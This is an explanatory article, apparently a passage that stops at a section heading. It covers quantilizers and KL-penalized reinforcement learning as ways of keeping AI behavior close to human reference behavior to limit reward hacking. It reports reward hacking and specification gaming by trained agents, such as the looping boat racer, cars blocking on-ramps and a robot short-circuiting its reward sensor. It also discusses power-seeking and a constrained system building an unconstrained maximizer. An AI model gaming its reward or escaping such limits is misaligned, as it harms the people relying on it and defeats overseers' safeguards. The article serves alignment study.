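# Staying close to human behavior as a safety constraint on optimization

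## What does it mean to keep an AI close to human behavior, and why do it?

Keeping an AI system close to human behavior can limit the damage from a badly specified goal. Designers let the system pursue some measure of success but restrict how far its behavior may move from a reference that imitates people. AI safety researchers have proposed several versions of this idea. Such constraints are also ordinary engineering practice, and developers have used them to train language models since at least 2020.

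Such systems usually learn by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The true reward measures what the designers want, but they can seldom write it down, so they train the system on a stand-in called the proxy reward.

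*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything back where it belongs. That is hard to measure, so the designer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, and the robot may then learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the proxy reward goes up but the true reward doesn't, or even falls. In a real case that Dharna and colleagues recount, a system trained on the score of a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

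Optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. Resources are limited (the amounts x and y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20), and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, some resources are unused, so happiness can rise to about 3.6 without reducing beauty. After that, more happiness means less beauty. When the proxy reaches its maximum, beauty is zero and the total is about 4.25, below the starting total of 6. The stretch where the proxy still rises while the true value falls is called overoptimization.

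Designers can only partly solve this problem by improving the proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when every possible policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. When designers can't make the proxy safe for all policies, they can instead restrict which policies the AI may follow.

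### The argument from familiar behavior

The argument for keeping an AI close to human behavior in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures a range of behavior and picks a score that tracks the goal within that range. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because when people drive, faster traffic means shorter trips. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the autonomous cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, and the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 under a standard model of human driving to about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so the behavior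 that made average speed look like a reasonable proxy didn't include this case.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the general pattern extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In its account, typical outputs stay within the range where the proxy tracks the goal, but optimization pushes the system out of that range, often with little warning.

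Jessica Taylor, who worked on the problem as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument more precise in *Another view of quantilizers*. Suppose the proxy overstates the true value of actions by at most k on average across the reference distribution. An action with probability p adds only p times its own error to that average, so the proxy can overstate its value by as much as k/p without breaking the guarantee. The worst possible error is 10k for an action that makes up a tenth of ordinary behavior, and a million times k for one that occurs once in a million times. A search for the highest proxy score will favor large overestimates wherever they exist, and the guarantee allows the largest ones among rare actions.

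The same reasoning applies when a model learns the reward from people's judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment in training language models on human preferences, the researchers trained the reward model on comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They penalized departures from their starting model partly to keep new summaries similar to the ones in those comparisons.

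I would not want the argument to carry more than it can, and two gaps are visible at once.

The proxy may also be wrong on familiar behavior. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* was biased toward length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Staying close to ordinary summaries does not correct this kind of error. It can also discourage good behavior that is unusual. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that professionals at first took for an operator's mistake. Distance from human play doesn't distinguish such a move from a blunder or an exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the trade-off for language models, which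 is that the usual penalty keeps the proxy accurate but also limits how much the policy can learn.

### People, the model of people, and the optimized system

"Close to human behavior" can mean close to what people actually do or close to a model of it, and the difference matters. The trusted policy, τ, is the behavior of the actual people the system should resemble. The reference policy, ρ, is the distribution from which designers measure departures. It is usually a model trained to imitate people, and is also known as the base policy or the prior. The optimized policy, π, results from training on the proxy reward.

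In the summarization experiment, τ was the behavior of the people who wrote the summaries in a collection of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a language model, ρ, to predict those summaries. They then started reinforcement learning from ρ and penalized departures from it, which produced π. The penalty measured how far π departed from ρ, not how far it departed from the people's behavior.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume only that "trusted" people would avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, and they allow that these people could be randomly chosen. Imitating people is attractive because events should then unfold much as they would if the people had been acting all along (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*). This standard is modest, but it rules out catastrophes that people do not cause.

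To compare constraints, suppose an AI assistant does office tasks for a company and could, during any task, wipe the company's records beyond recovery. Call this action h. The reference policy takes it once in a million tasks, so ρ(h) = 0.000001. Suppose also that a fault in the automatic check that grades the work gives h a higher score than any other action. Reinforcement learning will then tend to make h more frequent, and a constraint is useful to the extent that it keeps π(h) small.

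The one-in-a-million figure may reflect how often a careless clerk really wipes the records, or it may be an artifact of imperfect imitation, and no clerk would ever wipe them. The reference policy looks the same in both cases, but in the second, even a perfect copy of it would on rare occasions wipe the records, which the trusted people never do.

### Measuring a departure

The basic quantity is the density ratio, π(a)/ρ(a), which is how many times as often the optimized policy takes action a as the reference policy does. (The formulas here omit the situation, which is the same for both policies.) If training raised the frequency of h from one in a million to one in a thousand, its density ratio would be 1,000. A constraint on the whole policy has to combine the ratios for all actions into one number, which can be done in several ways.

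The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over what the optimized policy π does. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for π that an observer should expect to collect when π is acting but the observer doesn't know which of the two policies is.

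Exchanging the two policies gives a different quantity:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σₐ ρ(a) ln[ρ(a)/π(a)]

KL(ρ‖π) averages over what the reference policy does, so it is large when the optimized policy has nearly stopped doing something that the reference does often. Papers on language models usually call KL(π‖ρ) the reverse direction and KL(ρ‖π) the forward one.

The direction of the KL divergence matters a lot for safety. Suppose the optimized policy π spends half its time on an action that the reference policy ρ never takes, and otherwise behaves like ρ. Then KL(π‖ρ) is infinite, because the new action has probability zero under ρ. But KL(ρ‖π) is only ln 2, about 0.69, because it averages only over actions that ρ takes. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes this second, forward direction so that the optimized model can find solutions the reference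 would never produce. A designer who wants to exclude unfamiliar behavior needs the reverse direction, KL(π‖ρ), which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as discouraging outputs that are unlikely under the reference.

Imitation learning measures the divergence in the other direction. Training a model on human demonstrations amounts to minimizing KL(τ‖ρ), the divergence from the demonstrators to the model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains. That loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so training favors models that leave some probability almost everywhere, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "broad, permissive support". Giving a little probability to something the demonstrators never do barely raises the loss. If the clerks never wipe the records, and the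 model matches them perfectly except for a one-in-a-million chance of wiping them (h), then KL(τ‖ρ) is about 0.000001, where zero would be a perfect match.

Cohen and colleagues point out that π may not be close to τ even if π is close to ρ and ρ closely imitates τ. This is because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In the office example, suppose π equals ρ exactly. The divergence between them is zero and the imitation error is a millionth, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes does what the clerks never do.

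Chi-squared divergence uses the density ratio itself in place of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) [π(a)/ρ(a) − 1]

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the density ratio minus one, taken, as with KL divergence, over what the optimized policy does. It grows much faster than KL divergence when rare actions become common. At a density ratio of 1,000, the term being averaged is about 6.9 for KL divergence and 999 for chi-squared divergence.

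Total variation distance ignores ratios and looks at differences:

TV(π, ρ) = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − ρ(a)|

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. It lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the order of the policies.

### Nats, tokens and whole episodes

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms, as above, is measured in nats. Each additional nat corresponds to another factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, so a small number of nats can describe a large change. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,026. If a certain kind of response makes up one in 22,026 of the reference policy's responses, a policy that gave only responses of that kind, in their original proportions, would be 10 nats from the reference.

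A figure in nats means little until one knows what it covers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training software commonly estimates the divergence one token at a time. The estimate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, is the log-probability of the chosen token under the optimized policy minus its log-probability under the reference. Added up over a response, these differences give the log-ratio for the response as a whole. For a language model, the divergence over a whole episode is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

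KL(whole episode) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ]

A small average divergence per token adds up over a long response. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. The average also doesn't show how the divergence is distributed, and nearly all of it may fall on a few tokens that strongly influence everything after them. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of the total, and a limit on that total is called a divergence budget.

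The formulas above apply to the probabilities of actions in a given situation. In tasks with many steps, they work equally well on occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state, or each state and action, over time. The choice matters because two policies that differ only slightly at each step can still end up in different states.

### Four families of method

Quantilization picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by the proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper* presents it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. KL-regularized reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, proportional to the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A third family of methods starts with behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy recorded human actions, and then improves on the clone with search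 or reinforcement learning while keeping the result close to it. Conservative offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior, without new trials, and keeps the learned policy within the range the records cover.

Methods that keep an AI close to human behavior were designed for different purposes. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) observes that quantilization was designed to cope with errors in the reward, while earlier mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning were not. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar distinction for offline reinforcement learning, which addresses limited data coverage and normally assumes the reward is correct.

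## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as an alternative to maximizers, which always take the action with the highest proxy reward. The designer of a quantilizer sets one number, the fraction q. For a single decision the procedure runs as follows:

1. Rank the available actions by proxy reward and note the probability of each under the reference policy ρ.
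2. Starting from the highest-scoring action, add up the reference probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. Discard every action below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, giving each a probability of ρ(a)/q.

The total usually reaches q partway through an action, and that action gets whatever probability is left over. Suppose an office assistant has to answer a customer's complaint and q is 0.05:

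| Reply | Proxy reward | Reference probability ρ | Quantilizer's probability π | Density ratio π/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, refund and voucher | 9 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Apology and refund | 8 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 7.5 |
| Personal apology | 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard apology | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The average proxy reward rises from 5.62 under the reference policy to 8.4. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer that chooses only among actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

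A language model has too many possible responses to list, so a designer can instead draw many responses from ρ, score them, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n sampling approximates this procedure.

### The theorem and its proof

Step 4 puts a ceiling on every action:

π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q

Actions above the cut-off sit exactly at the ceiling, actions below it have probability zero, and the one at the cut-off falls somewhere in between. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

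E_π[c] = Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ ρ(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_ρ[c]

So a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its reference policy. MIRI gives the examples of q = 0.1, where the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and q = 0.01, where it is at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that the harm c is never negative, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, or even that a particular kind of harm exists.

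In the office example, a maximizer would wipe the company's records (action h) every time. The reference policy does so once in a million tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand tasks, and it reaches that limit here because the faulty check ranks h first. If losing the records costs 10 million dollars, the expected loss per task is 10 dollars under the reference policy and 1,000 dollars under the quantilizer.

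That is much better than maximizing but still a hundred times worse than the reference policy. Because the theorem concerns ρ, not τ, the quantilizer can also multiply artifacts of imperfect imitation.

The ceiling also doesn't limit behavior that is already fairly common. With q = 0.01, any action that the reference policy takes at least 1 percent of the time can become certain. Where the reference policy hardly varies, a quantilizer has little room to choose better actions. If clerks answer some request in the same way 99.9 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 must give that answer at least 90 percent of the time, however badly it scores.

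### Why no other policy does better under the same limit

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's for every cost function. Any such policy must give each action a probability of at most ρ(a)/q. If it gave some action more, it would exceed the cost limit under a cost function that assigns a positive cost to that action and zero to all others.

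To get the most proxy reward under the ceiling, the designer gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting policy is the quantilizer, and no other policy with the same guarantee gets more proxy reward.

This optimality depends on the designer not knowing which actions are harmful. A designer who knows that wiping the records is bad can forbid it and do better than the theorem guarantees. But the result shows a weakness in some similar methods. Carey points out that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that has zero probability under the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint, every individual action has probability zero. A system that always picks the action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to people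 can therefore do unlimited damage in the worst case. The theorem can protect against this only if the system spreads its choices over a range of actions.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its reference policy does. Its KL divergence from that policy is therefore at most ln(1/q) nats, or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. KL-regularized training also spreads its choices, but it limits an average over actions, so a KL limit of 4.6 nats doesn't put a comparable cap on each action.

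### Setting q

The theorem translates directly into a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost, and the hidden cost averages at most k under the reference policy. Then

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term but makes the second worse. For example, suppose the reference policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 0.5.

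| q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | −400 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1, no better than that of plain imitation at 0.01, and useless at 0.001. Yet the average proxy reward, which is what the designer can observe, improves all the way down the table.

*Embedded Agency* objects that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It suggests deciding in advance how much expected error, r, is acceptable, and setting q = k/r. With k = 0.5 and r = 5, that gives the 0.1 in the table. This method is sound if someone knows k, but k is the average size of errors that nobody has identified, and *Embedded Agency* offers no way to estimate it. A company under commercial pressure would find it easy to persuade itself that k is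 small. I think this is a serious objection to relying on quantilizers in practice, though it doesn't affect the theorem.

### The missing part of the goal must be a cost

The proof fails if c can be negative, and Carey worked out what this means for the goals designers actually have. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward, which is everything the designer left out. He calls the demonstrations adequate if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. Taylor's guarantee holds when the implicit reward is never positive, so that what the designer left out can only lower the true reward.

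Suppose instead that clerks also do some good that the proxy doesn't measure. In 99 tasks out of 100, they provide a service worth 1 unit, and in the hundredth they do damage worth 99. These effects average zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. If the damaging behavior has the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it every time and loses 99 units per task.

Carey extended the guarantee to cases like this one, provided the unmeasured good never exceeds some amount b. The amount by which an action falls short of b is then never negative, and it averages at most k + b. The quantilizer's loss is therefore at most (k + b)/q − b, which is the 99 units in the example. This bound rises with b, so a large enough b leaves no useful guarantee.

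Carey proved that when the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good but never worse than some fixed loss, quantilizing is again the wrong choice, because either maximizing the proxy or exact imitation has a better guarantee. Maximizing the proxy can lose no more than the fixed loss, and imitation can lose no more than k on average.

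It is hard to say how often the condition holds. It seems reasonable for a narrow task, such as scheduling deliveries, where the main worry is harmful side effects. It is less plausible for decisions with large and varied consequences. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In such a setting, people's ordinary decisions may combine great harms with equally great benefits, and a quantilizer can keep the harms while losing the benefits.

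### Many choices in a row

If a quantilizer makes T decisions instead of one, and quantilizes each separately, the probability of any sequence of T actions is at most (1/q)ᵀ times its probability under the reference policy.

Suppose that wiping the records beyond recovery takes three steps: getting administrator rights, switching off the backups and clearing a disk. Clerks have ordinary reasons for each step and take it 1 percent of the times they could, independently of the others, so they take all three once in a million times. If the faulty check ranks each step first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty and wipes the records. Each decision satisfies the theorem because it makes one step only 100 times as likely, but together the three decisions make the harm a million times as likely.

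When each choice does its own separate damage, expected harm still rises by a factor of at most 100, however many tasks there are. Over 1,000 tasks in which a single action wipes the records, the expected number of wipes goes from 0.001 for a human to at most 0.1 for the quantilizer. The factor can be higher when harm depends on a combination of choices, and a designer can't usually be sure that no such harms exist.

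One response is to quantilize whole policies or plans. The system ranks complete courses of action and picks from the top fraction q. The factor 1/q then applies once to the whole episode, so the probability of the three-step wipe rises from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand.

Quantilizing a whole sequence of decisions limits how much more likely any sequence can become, but it optimizes much more weakly than quantilizing each decision separately. Suppose there are 20 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, and the reference policy chooses by coin flip, getting 10 right on average. Quantilizing each decision with q = 0.5 gets all 20 right, but makes that sequence about a million times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing the whole sequence with q = 0.01 makes no sequence more than 100 times as likely, and gets about 15.7 right on average. With the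 same limit, the improvement per decision shrinks as the episode gets longer.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, found a middle way for Markov decision processes, which are models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. She assumes that the hidden cost attaches to states and adds up over time. What then matters is the occupancy measure d, or how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Her "quantilal" policy maximizes

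expected proxy reward − k · maxₛ [d_π(s)/d_ρ(s)]

The largest ratio of state visits replaces 1/q. The policy can differ from the reference policy at many steps, as long as it doesn't reach any state far more often than the reference would. In the three-step example, "records wiped" is a state, so the penalty depends on how often the system gets there by any route.

As with an ordinary quantilizer, the best policy may have to randomize. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that an algorithm can find this policy exactly, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, if future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle in small problems. The method needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, and the states have to record everything relevant to the harm. For example, if the states don't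 record whether backups are off, the method's assumptions don't cover harm that depends on it.

### What the system samples from

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) identifies a further weakness of quantilizing whole policies, which arises when a robot observes a false reward in some states. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. There may be many policies that pass through the shower and few that score well elsewhere. A policy chosen at random from the high-scoring ones would then probably be one that takes the robot into the shower.

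Everitt and colleagues therefore had their agent sample states. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high rewards are plentiful, meaning that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

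If a fraction f of the states give false readings, the worst case is that all of them pass the threshold and are really worth nothing. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass, so the average true reward is at least

δ · [1 − f/(1 − δ)]

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fall short by nearly 1.

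The protection in this result comes from honest high-reward states outnumbering corrupt ones and from the agent giving each state an equal chance, not from human behavior. The result assumes that the agent can stay in any state it likes, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is seldom true of real tasks. They also give a version without this assumption, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it would need.

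The objection that a quantilizer is really a maximizer also depends on the choice of distribution. If the reference distribution covers all possible strategies, written as computer programs and generated by coin flips, a program n bits long has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The highest-scoring program of that length, however dangerous, is therefore either in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution or scores no better than the programs there. So a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ performs at least about as well on the proxy as a maximizer restricted to n-bit programs. Nearly all random programs do nothing useful, so the designer would have to make q extremely small to get any work done, and with q that small the quantilizer may select powerful and harmful strategies.

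I find this argument convincing for random programs but much less so for human behavior. People do useful work most of the time, so a moderate q is enough. Picking from the top quarter of what human operators do with a robot amounts to about 2 bits of selection, and q = 0.01 amounts to fewer than 7. So little selection is unlikely to pick out an elaborate strategy that the operators would practically never produce.

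*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution, among other decision procedures. Suppose a system can reach ten outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running, and q is 0.1. The quantilizer then always picks the top-ranked outcome, and shuffling the rewards among the outcomes puts one of those nine on top in 90 percent of cases. Quantilizing therefore does nothing to remove the tendency to seek power when every outcome has equal weight.

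MIRI argues that people rarely try to seize control of resources, so a quantilizer will rarely do so either. The theorem supports this for dramatic seizures of power, since a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to attempt one as people are. It doesn't protect against modest steps that people take regularly, such as asking for wider access to a computer system. If clerks do that in 1 percent of tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can do it in every task.

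*Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's reply is that a quantilizer would seldom hand a task to a maximizer, because that would be a bizarre thing for a person to do. Whether this is true depends on the reference data. Building a maximizer may be rare enough in an office where nobody writes software, but it is ordinary behavior at a firm whose staff launch automated optimizers every day. Once the new system is running, nothing limits how often it takes an action to 1/q times how often people do.

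### Experiments and implementations

Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it at every step for being further to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, while the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

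He used 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. He built each quantilizer by ranking the recordings by proxy reward, keeping the top fraction q and training a network by behavior cloning only on those. He compared the quantilizers with a network cloned from all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although his description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

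The reinforcement learning agents gamed all three tasks. In Mountain Car the car stayed on the hill without finishing, in Hopper the robot leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball the agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

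This isn't the pattern the theory predicts. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three in which the missing part of the goal is purely a penalty. Lack of data may be part of the explanation, since the top 1 percent of the pinball recordings is about four games, compared with 38 attempts for Hopper. The 1/q ceiling also applies only to the exact distribution the network should sample from, and a network trained on so little data only approximates it. The experiments show that selective imitation can avoid some reward hacking, but they are weak evidence about the theorem.

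Drawing samples from a large generative model would avoid the shortage of recordings. Adam Jermyn considered this in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) and concluded that it offers little advantage. A quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to generate around 100 responses for every one in the top fraction when q = 0.01, and around a million when q = 0.000001. Jermyn's point about danger is compatible with the theorem, which limits how much worse than the model a quantilizer can be but does not guarantee that it will be safer than another system of equal ability.

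LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of work on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design and lists no implementations from 2025 or 2026.

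## How does a KL penalty hold a model near its starting point?

KL-regularized reinforcement learning has no cut-off like a quantilizer's. The policy may move any distance from the reference, but each nat of divergence costs it reward. Training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

Here a is a whole response, r is the proxy reward, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from ρ. When β = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as β grows, the best policy approaches ρ.

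### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/ρ(a)] + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in ρ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

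The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a model answers factual questions and a reward model scores the answers. One answer in a thousand contains invented citations, and the reward model scores these answers far too high.

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference ρ | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
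|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 1 | 0.899 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Thorough answer | 2 | 0.100 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Invented citations | 6 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Halving β takes the invented citations from 11 percent of answers to 93 percent, and the divergence from 0.49 nats to 6.2.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, write the same solution as odds between two outputs:

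π*(a)/π*(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

A response that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference model therefore becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by about 6.9β. A response that the reference model never gives still has a probability of zero. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so a good image that the reference model seldom produces stays rare, which He and colleagues regard as a defect.

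If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the best policy makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. This limit resembles the quantilizer's ceiling of 1/q, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example R is 5, so the ceiling is about 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. If the reward model's scores have no upper limit, there is no ceiling.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

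Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has this form, with ρ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

The Bayesian interpretation is clearest when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose r is the log-probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, and β = 1. Then π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reader finding the text inoffensive. If one text has a 90 percent chance of being found inoffensive and another has a 30 percent chance, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's is 3 times as large under π* as under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, as if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive. One judgment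 therefore counts as much stronger evidence when β is small. Most reward models do not output the log-probability of such a definite event, and for them the likelihood is a formal device.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why tuned models stay fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect, whereas the penalty makes training aim for a distribution over many texts. The reading also distinguishes the error of choosing the wrong target distribution from that of approximating the right one badly. It doesn't correct the first error, because updating on a faulty reward produces a faulty target.

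The optimum is where training would end if it ran to convergence, but real runs often stop earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) measured how far trained policies fell short of the optimum. They used a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the reward was an automatic rating of how positive a text sounded. They estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policies were still well short of the optimum for their divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

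Stopping early can make a weak penalty look strong. In the example with β = 0.5, the model has to produce invented citations before training can reward them, and at first it does so only once in a thousand answers. A run that stops soon enough may therefore look harmless, even though with more training the share of answers with invented citations would move toward 93 percent.

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which lets training go further. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the optimum after k rounds is therefore the one for β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 give the result in the 93 percent column of the table. In that paper's experiments, however, resets earned a much higher true reward than a smaller β did. The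 formula for the optimum cannot explain this difference, so the path that training takes evidently matters too.

### Charging the penalty during training

One common method subtracts the penalty from the reward. For a response drawn from π, the reward becomes

r(a) − β ln[π(a)/ρ(a)]

The reward model usually scores only the finished response, while the penalty applies to each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty is 0.69β. If the reference gives it 0.75, the policy receives a bonus of 0.41β. Only the average penalty over the policy's possible tokens is guaranteed not to be negative. Because these penalties are part of the reward, training also discourages early tokens that lead to large penalties later.

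A fixed β doesn't fix the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β as training went on:

1. Measure the divergence and compute its relative error, (measured − target)/target.
2. Limit that error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × error.

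If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL divergence is 11, the penalty coefficient β rises by 1 percent. β never changes by more than 2 percent in one step. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones, each about 24 tokens long.

A hard budget rules out any policy whose divergence exceeds a set amount. When the budget binds, the best policy within it usually has the same exponential form, with β at whatever value uses up the budget. The budget matters when the reward is badly wrong, because with a fixed β, a large enough error can outweigh the penalty for any departure. Suppose the reward model gives the invented citations 12 points instead of 6. With β fixed at 1, their share in the best policy rises from 11 percent to 98 percent. With a budget of 0.49 nats, their share cannot pass about 13 percent, however high the score.

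Developers can crudely enforce a KL budget by stopping training when the divergence reaches the limit, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one within the budget.

### The separate limit on each update

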